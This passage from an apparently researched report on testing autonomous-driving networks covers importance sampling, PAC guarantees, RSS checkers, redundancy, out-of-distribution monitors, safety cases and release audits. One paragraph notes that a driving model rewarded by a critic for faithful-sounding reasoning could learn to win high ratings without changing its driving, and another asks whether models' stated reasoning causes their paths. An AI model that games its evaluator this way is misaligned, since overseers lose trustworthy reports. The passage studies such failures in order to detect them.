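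Li and colleagues argue that some collisions in the Leaderboard's staged events are unavoidable, for instance when a pedestrian walks into the side of the car. This may excuse part of MILE's poor score on Longest6, where it had collisions in 55 of the 116 events in which a pedestrian steps out. But InterFuser had collisions in only 4 of the same events and Transfuser in only 2, so most were probably avoidable for a car driving as slowly as those two. MILE's higher speed may have contributed to its collisions.

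The Leaderboard also exposed faults that the critical tests missed. InterFuser and MILE crossed safely in most of the traffic-light tests, where the light had just turned yellow. The researchers then showed them a light that was already red, and both drove through it. They had passed the harder test because they did not obey red lights. On the Leaderboard, MILE ran as many as 1.71 red lights per kilometre, and Transfuser ignored stop signs, which the critical tests did not include. A developer therefore needs to test ordinary driving as well as difficult cases.

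### What an unsuccessful search proves

A search that finds no failure shows only that this method, with this many runs, found none among the situations it could generate. It does not put an upper limit on the failure rate, because the search did not draw situations at random. It also does not cover scenario types that nobody included.

A search that finds no failures is stronger evidence of safety if the same method finds failures that are known to exist. A developer can test the method on an older release with, say, 20 documented faults, or on a copy of the network that engineers have deliberately damaged. Finding nothing in the new release is informative if the search found 18 of the 20 faults in the older one, but means very little if it found only 3. This check measures only how well the search finds faults like the known ones, and a retrained network may have new kinds.

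### Importance sampling

Importance sampling uses deliberately dangerous tests to estimate how often crashes happen in ordinary traffic. The tester makes dangerous situations more common than they are in reality and then gives each crash a smaller weight to compensate:

estimated crash rate = (1 ÷ *n*) × sum over all crashes of *p*(*x*) ÷ *q*(*x*)

Here *n* is the number of runs, *p*(*x*) is the probability of situation *x* in real traffic, and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the test.

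Suppose 1 cut-in in 10,000 is very close, and the car crashes in 1% of those and in no others. The true rate is one crash per million cut-ins, so plain sampling needs 100 million runs to estimate it with a relative error of 10%. A tester can instead make half of the runs very close cut-ins and weight each crash by 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002, to correct for oversampling them. In 20,000 runs, about 10,000 are very close and about 100 end in a crash. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, or one in a million. The relative error is still about 10%, but the tester needs only 1/5,000 as many runs.

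The estimate can be far too low if the car also fails in situations the tester did not expect. Suppose that in 1 cut-in in 100,000 the gap is normal but low sun hides the other car, and that the car crashes in half of these. This raises the true rate from one crash per million cut-ins to six. The test includes only 10,000 cut-ins with a normal gap, so it will produce an average of 0.05 crashes of this kind, and there is a 95% chance that it produces none. In that case, the tester still reports one crash per million, with an apparent error of 10%.

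In the other 5% of cases, the estimate is much too high. A crash with a normal gap has a weight of about 2, so one such crash raises the estimate to about 100 per million. The method is correct on average over many repetitions, but a developer who runs it once will usually get a figure that is too low. If the test leaves out normal gaps, it will always miss these crashes.

Testers cannot detect a missed failure region from the calculated error, because that error reflects only the crashes they have seen. They can reduce the risk of missing one by searching for failures in many different ways before they choose the test proportions, and by keeping a large share of ordinary runs.

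### Learning which situations to test

Engineers cannot choose the test proportions by hand for real traffic, where many vehicles move for minutes at a time. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng and colleagues trained the surrounding vehicles to set these proportions. The vehicles learned from recorded human driving, and at critical moments they make dangerous manoeuvres more often than people do. The method records how much more often and weights the results to correct for the difference.

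Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with this task because dangerous moments are rare, so the network gets very little useful feedback. Feng and colleagues removed the uncritical moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They tested a real automated car among simulated vehicles on a motorway track and an urban track, and reported that the evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than in ordinary simulated traffic.

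This speed-up depends on knowing which moments are critical. Engineers can judge this from positions and speeds for most collisions between vehicles, but not when an end-to-end network brakes hard for a shadow on an empty road. Even for ordinary conflicts, a test environment that suits one car may not suit another, so *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense reinforcement learning to adapt the environment.

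Farid and colleagues at Zoox choose which recorded drives to simulate again. They trained a model on 14 million ten-second recordings by hiding parts of each scene and having the model fill them in. The model summarises each scene as 64 numbers, and similar scenes get similar numbers, so a program can sort them into groups. A second part of the model, trained on 80,000 simulated results, predicts how likely the car is to crash in each scene. The sampling method then draws from every group, but more often from the difficult ones.

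To check the method, they simulated all 800,000 recordings in a separate set, about 50,000 miles of driving, and found 1,300 collisions. Selecting only the scenes with the highest predicted difficulty found collisions fastest, but it left out 8% of the groups entirely and gave no direct way to estimate the total number of collisions. The combined method covered every group well and allowed such an estimate. For example, if a tester runs 200 of the 1,000 scenes in a group and 3 end in a collision, the estimate for the whole group is 15.

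The 1,300 collisions amount to one every 38 miles, far too many for a real car. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that some of the collisions in their training data were false, for example because the simulated car departed from the recorded drive. The trial is therefore useful for comparing ways of choosing scenes, but not for estimating the car's crash rate.

The difficulty model is also trained on crashes of earlier software, so it may give a low score to a scene that only the new release handles badly. It receives no images, so, like Mühlenstädt and Bause's network, it cannot distinguish cut-ins that differ only in glare. Simulating a cut-in in clear weather would therefore count as evidence about the same cut-in in blinding sun.

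### Guarantees from random tests

A developer who draws tests at random can make a claim that is "probably approximately correct" (PAC). "Approximately" means that the claim may be false for a small share of situations, ε, and "probably" means that there is a small chance, η, that the tests were misleading. If every test passes, the number needed is:

*n* ≥ ln(η) ÷ ln(1 − ε)

If the car passes 688 random tests, we can be 99.9% confident (η = 0.1%) that it fails in at most 1% of the situations the tests are drawn from (ε = 1%). This is the zero-failure bound for test miles, applied to simulated runs.

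A 1% failure rate would still be disastrous on the road. If a pedestrian steps out in front of a car once every 10 miles and the car hits 1% of them, it has a collision every 1,000 miles. Human drivers have about one reported crash of any kind every 526,000 miles. To show with the same confidence that this scenario alone does not cause crashes more often than that, the developer would need about 364,000 runs without a failure.

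The guarantee also holds only for situations drawn from the same distribution as the tests. Suppose the car fails whenever the sun is very low, and such situations make up 0.1% of that distribution. There is about a 50% chance that 688 tests include none of them. On a winter commute where the sun is that low 20% of the time, the car would fail in 20% of situations, even though the guarantee was valid for the test distribution.

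Testers can learn more from the same runs if they record the safety margin as well as whether the car passed. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning* (2022) trains a simple model to predict the margin from the scenario's parameters. The tester uses random runs to estimate the largest error in the model's predictions, again with a PAC guarantee. A program can then check the simple model mathematically over the whole parameter range, which is not feasible for the driving system itself.

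Suppose the simple model never predicts a distance below 1.5 metres, its error is at most 1 metre, and the safety requirement is 0.2 metres. The worst case is 0.5 metres, so the car passes the check. With an error of up to 1.4 metres, the worst case would be 0.1 metres and the car would fail. The method then divides the parameter range into safe and unsafe regions, which helps engineers decide where to test next.

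The result still allows failures in a small share of situations, and those situations can all be similar. MILE's merging failures occurred when the approaching car was somewhere between 7.5 and 12.5 metres away. If a tester drew that distance evenly from 0 to 520 metres, the widest range in the study, this band would make up less than 1% of the tests. A claim of 99% success could therefore be true even if the car crashes every time another car is 10 metres away.

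## Limits, monitors and backup systems around the learned policy

Random tests can miss a narrow band of distances in which a car always crashes, so many developers add a simpler program that runs while the car is driving, checks each path the network proposes and blocks unsafe ones. If engineers can verify that program by ordinary methods, they may not need to verify the network, because its dangerous mistakes would never reach the steering or brakes. For the left turn, the program only needs to calculate whether the gap is long enough, regardless of why the network proposed the turn.

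### From proposed path to safe stop

A typical design repeats this loop several times a second:

1. The network proposes a path for the next few seconds.
2. The checker compares the path with fixed limits, such as the edge of the road and the distance to other vehicles.
3. If the path passes, the car follows it. If not, a simpler planner supplies a replacement, such as braking in the lane.
4. If the fault persists or no acceptable path remains, the car makes a safe stop.

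*SafetyNet* (2021) tested a learned planner with a rule-based fallback layer in simulation. The layer reduced collisions by 95% and close calls by 40%. Collisions stayed near zero regardless of how mature the learned planner was, as expected if safety depends on the layer rather than the network. The layer stepped in mostly because a planned path left the drivable surface, met another road user's predicted position, allowed too small a gap, hit a fixed obstacle or required impossible steering.

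Even a simple layer can contain errors. *SafetyNet* describes a fault in the system's implementation that appeared when the car was driving close to the dividing line and an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed.

### A minimum following distance

The best-known rules for such a checker are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed at the Israeli supplier Mobileye. RSS turns a driver's legal duty of care into formulas. The simplest gives the minimum distance between two cars in one lane:

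d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² ÷ (2 b_min) − v_f² ÷ (2 b_max)

- **v_r** and **v_f** are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- **ρ** is the rear car's response time.
- **a** is the hardest the rear car may accelerate during that time.
- **b_min** is the least braking the rear car applies afterwards.
- **b_max** is the hardest braking expected of the front car.

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

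Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). With illustrative values of ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 6 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the minimum distance is 15 + 0.25 + 80.1 − 56.3, or about 39 metres.

Once the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car may take up to the response time to react, then must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The minimum gap leaves enough room for this response, so a car that always responds this way cannot hit the one in front. This proof covers every speed and gap, including those nobody tested.

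It also depends on the front car never reversing or braking harder than b_max. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car needs 50 metres. With only 39 metres, it could hit the front car at about 42 km/h. An extremely high b_max would avoid this, but the car would then have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary and leave 95 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to choose the values.

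RSS guarantees that the car will not cause a crash, as its rules define causing one, but the car may still have crashes that a careful driver would avoid. For example, under the rules in the 2017 paper, a car with a green light may drive at normal speed past a pedestrian waiting at a crossing. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible. A careful driver might have slowed down if the pedestrian was a small child.

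The guarantee also requires accurate perception. In the motorway example, overestimating the front car's speed by 10% cuts the calculated minimum distance from 39 metres to 27. If perception misses the front car completely, the rule sets no limit. A checker that relies on the network's object list misses every object the network misses, so it needs a separate perception system. That system is usually learned too, and engineers cannot fully verify it either.

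### Two systems that fail together

Developers try to solve the perception problem with redundancy. Suppose two perception systems each fail dangerously once in 10,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 10,000 × 10,000 hours, or 100 million hours. But if 1% of failures have a cause that affects both systems, joint failures occur about once in a million hours, or 100 times as often.

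In *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, sets a target of one perception failure in 50 million hours. He imagines a fleet of 100,000 robotaxis that each drive five hours a day. Across that fleet, two perception systems would fail together about every 200 days if their failures were independent, but every two days if 1% of failures had a common cause.

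Shashua compares the two systems to an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment. However, fog, a wrong map or an unusual trailer missing from both sets of training data could make both perception systems fail together.

In their 2017 paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for some dependence by multiplying the independent joint failure rate by a factor *c*, which would be about 100 in the example with 1% common causes. They expect the real factor to be small. They accept that fog and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but argue that in such weather cameras tend to miss objects while lidar tends to report objects that aren't there. This argument is plausible for fog, but it is not a measurement.

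Testing each system separately cannot measure how often both fail together. By the zero-failure formula, showing with 95% confidence that joint failures occur less than once in a million hours takes about 3 million hours of testing both systems together, and a limit of once in 100 million hours takes about 300 million. The paper's claim that about 100,000 hours of data can replace a billion therefore depends on the two systems failing almost independently.

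*The Safety Shell* (2023) reports simulations in which faults that affected both channels increased collisions in several two-channel designs. Adding a third channel helped the car keep driving safely, even though that channel also had limitations.

### What companies have published

The companies' descriptions of their own designs explain the intended structure but give no measured rate of joint failures.

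Mobileye claims that the chance of missing a critical object is the chance that its camera system misses it multiplied by the chance that its radar and lidar system misses it. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, extend this idea to decisions that are not a simple yes or no. A primary system proposes an answer, a guardian accepts or rejects it, and a fallback supplies another if the guardian rejects it. The final answer is wrong only if the guardian accepts a wrong proposal or the fallback is wrong after a rejection. If each part fails with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance of a wrong final answer is at most about 3ε².

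They also argue that feeding every sensor into one network doesn't provide this protection, because training may favour whichever sensor is easiest to learn from. They prove this only for a small artificial example, and Mobileye sells a competing design. But the warning is relevant to any developer who counts extra sensors as redundancy when a single network processes them all.

NVIDIA, which supplies chips and driving software, quotes its lead researcher on autonomous vehicles, Marco Pavone, as saying that end-to-end systems "preclude traditional compositional design and verification". A product brief from NVIDIA (2025) shows an end-to-end model running beside a modular system. Safety guardrails and signs of unusual input determine whether the car follows the end-to-end plan or a fallback. Self Driving Cars 360 describes the guardrails as "deterministic, rule-based functions", although they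 include a perception component. The two systems appear to receive the same sensor data, so a dirty camera could mislead both.

Waymo says its validation layer uses techniques that include reinforcement learning, which makes the layer harder to defend as a simple checker. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, warned in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models "still hallucinate", and this could also apply to an AI-based checker. Such a layer can still catch many errors if its mistakes differ from the driving model's, but Waymo's posts do not measure how often the two sets of mistakes coincide.

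### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

Fixed limits on a path do not detect a dirty lens or a street that looks unlike anything in the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring the sensor data, the surroundings, the flow of data, and the network's delays and outputs. Monitors need to catch sudden faults as well as slow changes. American regulators are investigating how well Tesla's system detects degraded visibility.

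Making a monitor react sooner also makes it raise more false alarms. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) treats unfamiliar conditions as a change in the pattern of prediction errors. Its monitor accumulates evidence of a change and raises an alarm when that evidence crosses a threshold. A higher threshold increases the average time between false alarms but delays real alarms. Because the method compares predicted movements with actual ones, it reacts only after predictions have started to go wrong.

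*Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) measured the delay in a related detector. The delay was 8.2 time steps when the detector had an exact model of the changed errors and 12.4 when it had none, which is more realistic for an unexpected situation. If each step lasted 0.1 seconds, a car at 30 m/s would travel about 37 metres during the longer delay.

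False alarms are a bigger problem when dangers are rare. Suppose a dangerous unfamiliar condition occurs once in 1,000 hours, and a monitor detects 95% of these conditions but also gives a false alarm every 10 hours. About 99% of its alarms will be false. A supervising driver may learn to ignore them, and a driverless car that stops at every alarm would make about 100 needless stops for every useful one.

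Some monitors check the network's internal signals for signs of failure. Advani (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether reading these signals helps with VAD, an end-to-end planner. Monitors were scored by AUROC, the chance that a monitor ranks a random failure as riskier than a random success. A monitor that read internal signals scored 0.868, while one that used only the car's motion, the route command and the planned path scored 0.924. This is encouraging for outside testers, who may not have access to the network. However, the comparison defined failure as a large average path error, which is a poor guide to crashes.

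### When the safeguard is the hazard

A strict checker can also cause crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that braking hard at high speed for a nonexistent object is dangerous if another car is close behind. If a checker did this once every 10,000 miles and 1 in 100 of these events led to a rear-end collision, the checker alone would cause one crash per million miles, about half the rate of reported crashes for human drivers.

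The response to a real danger may also be too harsh. In the simulations in *The Safety Shell*, RSS interventions required braking at 8 m/s², and the car could not continue when an object stayed in front of it. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) also notes that the required responses "may be quite harsh".

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that limits chosen for the worst road conditions, such as an icy hill, make the car impractical on flat, dry pavement. In the motorway example, if the rear car can brake at only 2 m/s² while the front car can still brake at 8, the minimum gap rises from 39 metres to 199. The paper proposes dividing the ODD into many small regions, each with its own proven limits. But the car would then have to recognise which region it is in, which again depends on perception.

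Defenders of these layers reply that a good planner should rarely trigger them and that early, mild corrections can prevent emergency braking. *SafetyNet* offers some support, since its fallback layer reduced uncomfortable braking by 92%, though it also increased passive behaviour by 29.5%. These results come from simulation, so they are weak evidence about how often false sensor readings would trigger such a layer on the road.

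Developers can also require agreement between sensors before a backup intervenes. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), BMW's level 3 system, Personal Pilot L3, switches to a fallback path when the car violates at least two limits, each calculated from a separate sensor channel. One faulty channel therefore can't trigger the switch, but neither can a hazard that only one channel detects, so the main system has to handle that hazard.

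A fallback can make a learned system safer, but developers need to count its false interventions as well as the crashes it prevents. They also need to test what happens when fallbacks activate in many cars at once, because a monitor that responds to fog could stop much of a city's fleet.

### Whether explanations reflect the driving

If the reasoning that a vision-language-action (VLA) model writes really determined its path, testers could use that reasoning to find out what the model had misunderstood.

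Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this on four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They edited each model's written reasoning, kept the images the same and had the model plan again. To separate the effect of meaning from that of wording, they subtracted the change in the path caused by paraphrasing the reasoning. The first two result columns below give the remaining change as a share of how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

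| Model | Decision rewritten | Reasoning deleted | Path went in the stated direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 8% | 19% | 187 of 202 cases |
| ORION | No clear effect | 7% | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 7% | 59 of 121 cases |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 19% | Under 1% | 71 of 155 cases |

AutoVLA's text usually matched the direction of its path, but rewriting the stated decision changed the path less than deleting the text did. The text can therefore describe a turn correctly without being its main cause. In Alpamayo-1.5, an NVIDIA model, the content of the text influenced the path more, but the path matched the stated direction less than half the time.

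The direction test may be too strict for the Alpamayo models, because they often describe small nudges within a lane, and on a bend the road's curve could determine which side the path ends on. The editing results don't have this weakness, and even the largest editing effect was only a fifth of the camera effect.

Manalu and colleagues also removed objects that the models had named as reasons for their actions. The models' new explanations no longer mentioned those objects, but their new paths did not always match the explanations. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found no significant correlation between the accuracy of 13 models' answers about cause and effect in traffic and the accuracy of their paths.

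A car could check for mismatches between its reasoning and its planned path while driving, but *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) points out that the two are hard to compare. The reasoning may refer to yielding to a particular car, while the path is only a list of positions. Even a match would not prove that the path is safe, because a network that fails to detect a cyclist can produce an explanation and a path that agree with each other but don't account for the cyclist.

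*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) rewards a planner when a learned critic rates its reasoning as faithful to its path, with the aim of strengthening the link between the two. This may produce more useful explanations, but the planner could also learn to earn high ratings from the critic without changing how it chooses a path. To detect this, testers would need a separate check, such as editing the reasoning to see whether the path changes.

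## The safety case and monitoring after release

Scenario tests, road miles, simulation and runtime limits each leave gaps, so developers combine their results in a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It has five main parts:

- A *claim* is a statement that may be true or false, such as "the robotaxi yields to pedestrians at crossings".
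- *Evidence* is a result that bears on the claim, such as 2,000 simulated crossings without a collision.
- An *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim. In this case, it is that the simulator reproduces real crossings closely enough.
- An *assumption* is something the argument relies on without proof, such as that pedestrians will behave next year as they did in the recordings.
- A *defeater* is a reason the argument might fail. For example, the network may recognise simulated pedestrians by a flaw in the images that real pedestrians lack.

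A developer can try to refute this defeater by repeating some of the crossings on a test track with dummies. If the developer cannot refute a defeater, they have to weaken the claim or openly accept the doubt as residual risk.

### A short safety case for one city

Suppose a developer wants to run an end-to-end robotaxi without a driver in one city, at up to 45 mph and never in snow. Human drivers there have 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, about the same as in Waymo's benchmark. The safety case's top claim is that the new release will have at most half that rate, or 1.9 per million miles. To support it, the developer divides injury crashes by cause and adds up the limits on the rate for each cause.

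| Claim (injury crashes per million miles) | Evidence | Assumption | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hardware faults cause at most 0.1 | ISO 26262 analysis; faults that engineers cause on purpose on a test track | Engineers have listed the important faults | One fault disables the main computer and its backup |
| 2. Known scenario types cause at most 1.3 | 13,000 simulated scenarios, weighted by how often each occurs; paired track runs | Simulated passes are almost always right | The car fails in a narrow band of distances between the tested ones |
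| 3. Unknown scenario types cause at most 0.5 (**rests on unproven coverage**) | 50 events of new types in the driving log, all without a crash | The next new events will be no harder than the last 50 | The most dangerous types are too rare to have appeared yet |

The evidence for claim 3 is far too weak. If the car meets an unseen type of event once every 2,000 miles, as in the earlier example, the claim allows an injury crash in at most 1 of every 1,000 such events. Fifty events without a crash rule out only rates above about 6%. A rate of about 6% would mean 29 injury crashes per million miles, more than seven times the human rate for injury crashes of every kind.

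The developer would need about 3,000 unfamiliar events without an injury crash, according to the zero-failure formula. Collecting them would take 6 million miles, or more if new types of event become rarer as the log grows. Before release, these miles would have to be supervised, which makes them weaker evidence than unsupervised miles.

Writing out the safety case lets a reviewer see which number nobody has established and ask for a smaller first deployment or an independent backup system, although it does not make this evidence any stronger.

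### What the standards require of learned components

UL 4600, an American standard for driverless products, requires a safety case and lists topics it must address, including machine learning, maintenance and the operational design domain (ODD). It sets no pass mark for driving. The developer chooses the claims and defends them, and an independent assessor checks the result. This flexibility suits an end-to-end system, but the required topics also include perception, prediction and planning. A developer with a single network has to explain how the safety case covers each of these functions when none of them can be tested as a separate component.

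The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) has six stages for building the safety argument for a learned component. Engineers first define the component's role and the safety requirements that the wider system places on it. They turn these into requirements for the model, then set requirements for the data, train the model, verify it and integrate it into the vehicle. Each stage produces evidence and a piece of the argument.

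AMLAS works well for a pedestrian detector, because engineers can work out from the car's speed and brakes how far away the detector has to recognise a person. In a single-network system, the learned component is nearly all of the driving software. Its requirement is something like "never cross in front of a vehicle without enough time to clear", which engineers can't divide among parts. They can still follow all six AMLAS stages, but verification becomes a test of the whole car. The University of York's *Verification of the learned model* calls for evidence about "all defined operating scenarios", which leaves open whether enough scenarios have been defined.

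ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles. According to Jama Software (2025), its mandatory clauses include safety requirements, data, testing, safety analysis, measures during operation and an assurance argument, another name for a safety case. The document relies on an argument because "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would make the remaining risk acceptably low (quoted in slides from Critical Systems Labs), so each project needs its own.

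Like AMLAS, ISO/PAS 8800 starts from requirements passed down from the wider system. A worked example from BSI, the British standards body, refines these requirements together with a definition of the *input space*, the range of inputs the AI has to handle. For a network that drives from cameras, engineers can describe that range by weather, speed and road type, but they cannot list the visual patterns that might change the network's output. ISO/PAS 8800 focuses on machine learning in general without detailing methods such as deep neural networks, and ISO already lists it for revision (ISO, 2024).

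A safety case can also hide the missing requirements. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, by researchers at Warwick and a co-author from Wayve, applies a method called Assurance 2.0 to Wayve's end-to-end system. The method adds explicit defeaters and *side claims*; the side claims justify individual steps in the reasoning. The paper replaces the top claim, that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with the claim that it meets all its requirements, and adds a side claim that those requirements are complete and correct.

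The whole coverage problem lies in that side claim, that the high-level requirements are complete, because a car can meet every written requirement and still crash in a situation that none of them covers. The paper lists a documented review as evidence of completeness. Reviewers can find missing requirements, but they cannot show that none are missing. The paper also accepts that tests cannot cover the whole operating domain.

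### What counts as safe enough

The top claim also needs a definition of "acceptably safe". The most common one is *positive risk balance*, which means causing less harm than human drivers do. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) uses a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver as the benchmark, which is stricter than using the average car on the road. It also describes a French principle, "globally at least as good", under which a new system must match or exceed existing ones. Applied to an update, this would mean that a new release cannot be worse overall than the one it replaces.

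A second standard is a competent and careful human driver, who is sober and attentive. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, draft United Nations guidance from July 2026 lets manufacturers decide how to apply this standard, without favouring any approach. A manufacturer may use a model of a reference driver, as JAMA does, or describe the behaviour expected of a careful driver.

*Absence of unreasonable risk* is broader and less exact. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds this definition in UN and EU rules, but notes that both take human driving as the baseline and leave it unclear how to address anything beyond net accident statistics. Koopman supplies some of what is missing by requiring, besides lower total harm, that the car not drive negligently or shift risk onto vulnerable people. He also expects developers to follow industry safety standards, fix patterns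 of dangerous behaviour that would justify a recall, and deal with ethical concerns.

A fleet can meet some of these standards and fail others. Suppose a robotaxi fleet drives 10 million miles and has 15 injury crashes. In six of them, a car hits a road worker because the network confuses people in high-visibility clothing with traffic cones. Over the same distance, average drivers would have had 38 injury crashes, including one with a road worker. A model of a competent and careful driver would have had 20 but avoided those six.

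| Standard | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the average driver | Pass | 15 injury crashes instead of 38 |
| Competent and careful driver, judged on totals | Pass | 15 instead of 20 |
| Competent and careful driver, judged case by case | Fail | This driver would have avoided six of the crashes |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | Fail, once the operator knows the cause | The operator could keep the cars away from road works |
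| Koopman's conditions | Fail | Road workers face six times the usual risk |

Conversely, a car might match a careful driver in every scenario test but often brake for shadows, causing other drivers to hit it from behind. If this led to 45 injury crashes over the same distance, the car would be worse than the average driver.

Betschinske and colleagues call the risk in a single scenario *microscopic* and the average risk to society *macroscopic*. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, a Waymo paper by Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), argues that developers don't have to choose between the two. The road-worker example supports this view, because a developer who looked only at macroscopic risk would have no reason to fix the fault.

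### How developers decide to release

Favarò and colleagues describe Waymo's release decision in unusual detail. Waymo judges each release by twelve criteria. Several concern how the car drives, including its predicted crash rate, ability to avoid collisions, obedience to traffic rules and behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists. Others concern the work behind the release, such as whether engineers have finished the hazard analysis and resolved known problems on time. One criterion assesses coverage, partly by how often engineers still discover new scenarios that could cause serious injury. A falling discovery rate is useful evidence, but it has the same weakness as claim 3 in the example, because the rarest types of scenario may not have appeared yet.

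Specialists report on each criterion, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board can approve a release with limits, such as no driving in dense fog, a cap on the fleet's mileage, or fewer miles in a city where conditions are less certain.

No criterion has formal priority over the others. Waymo combines the twelve by judgement because its researchers think it is not yet possible to add every risk into one number. Waymo could therefore approve a release that does poorly on one criterion, although single events have blocked whole deployments in the past.

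Zoox, whose system has separate perception, prediction and planning functions, calculates one overall risk estimate. According to its own account, reprinted by CleanTechnica as *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), engineers combine the risks from driving software, vehicle hardware and remote staff into expected miles per collision, injury and death. The estimate for a change has to meet the company's targets. This makes releases easier to compare and leaves less room for persuasion, but the estimate depends partly on simulation, where a small share of tests passed in error can hide most of the real crashes. Zoox accepts that a rate alone is not enough for rare scenarios and adds a separate test set, in which the car has to do at least as well as ordinary human drivers. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) compares the publication to showing one's work on a maths problem,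 but Zoox's account omits the targets and results a reader would need to check the company's conclusion.

Developers that call their systems end-to-end have published less about their decisions. Waabi, a Canadian developer of self-driving lorries, describes its system as "end-to-end trained" in *Redefining safety*. The company moves from simulation to a closed course and then to public roads, and advances only "when safety criteria are met". Waabi's earlier *A Scalable Approach to Safety* (2023) gives the general aim of being at least as safe as a licensed, unimpaired human driver. In October 2025, Waabi ran lorries with nobody on board on a closed course. Waabi's *From closed course to public roads* (2025) calls the safety assessment that preceded this "rigorous" but does not name the assessor or the criteria.

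The Wayve case study is more structured. A full safety case on its template would contain at least 150 smaller cases, and the paper works through three groups of them, covering the requirements documents, the testing staff and the methods for monitoring cars after release. The evidence for the testing staff is their CVs and reports on their qualifications. Competent staff matter, but this evidence would be the same for a safe car and a dangerous one. Guan and colleagues find a similar gap across the field, where the public evidence for end-to-end systems is mainly benchmark results rather than safety certificates.

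| Developer | What outsiders can examine | What the public account omits | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | The criteria and decision process; crash rates after release, using Waymo's mileage | Current targets and the results for each release | Yes, of the safety-case process |
| Zoox | The method of estimating risk | Targets and results | None named |
| Waabi | The order of the testing stages | Criteria and results | None named |
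| Wayve | The structure of the case and types of evidence | Driving results and pass marks | None named |

The German testing company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's safety case programme. According to Waymo (2025), the auditors reviewed how the company writes claims, finds evidence and manages the safety case, and interviewed staff to see whether they followed the policies. They concluded that the programme meets an industry guideline and the international standard ISO 15026-2. This is good evidence that Waymo has a disciplined process, but TÜV SÜD did not independently measure how safely the cars drive.

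Another audit examined a company's claims in more depth. Edge Case, an American safety company, spent three months in 2026 reviewing the safety case of Aurora, which runs driverless lorries. It examined the structure of the whole case against UL 4600 and other standards, then checked a sample of the claims in detail. Aurora hired Edge Case, and Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board, though Edge Case says he has no influence over its projects or reports.

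Sampling also limits what such an audit can find. If 20 of 1,000 claims are wrong and auditors check 50 at random, they have about a 35% chance of finding none of the wrong ones. They can do better by starting with the claims that affect risk the most, such as claim 3 in the example.

### Testing the safety case on the road

A safety case makes predictions about driving, so an operator can test it after release. A *safety performance indicator* is a measurement linked to a claim, with a threshold chosen in advance. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt even if nobody has had a crash. In the example, claim 3 depends on cars meeting an unseen type of event only once every 2,000 miles. If they meet one every 500 miles, that is four times the assumed rate, and the developer has to revise the case.

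Crash and injury counts are *lagging* indicators because they measure harm that has already happened. *Leading* indicators, such as near misses and close following, accumulate faster but are useful only if they are related to crashes.

In October 2026, the European Commission presented a test of leading indicators on SHRP2, a large American collection of recordings from ordinary drivers' cars. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the data contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The Commission measured how well each indicator distinguished crashes from normal driving by its AUC (the AUROC used for failure monitors), on which guessing scores 0.5. Distance headway, the gap to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832.

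These are respectable scores, but crashes are so rare that most alarms would be false, as with monitors for unfamiliar inputs. With an AUC of 0.883, a threshold might flag 80% of stretches with a crash and 20% of normal ones. If one stretch in 10,000 contains a crash, the operator would get about 2,000 false alarms per crash and still miss a fifth of the crashes.

The indicators are better suited to comparing releases. If the share of flagged stretches rises from 20% to 25% after an update, about 1,000 independent stretches from each release would be enough to detect the change. The AUC does not show whether the new release will also crash more often. The scores also come from human drivers, and a network may fail without such warning.

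### Checking a retrained network

*Regression tests* check whether an update has broken something that used to work. Retraining an end-to-end network can change its behaviour in any situation, so engineers have to rerun the whole catalogue of test scenarios, and repeat a scenario several times if its results vary between runs.

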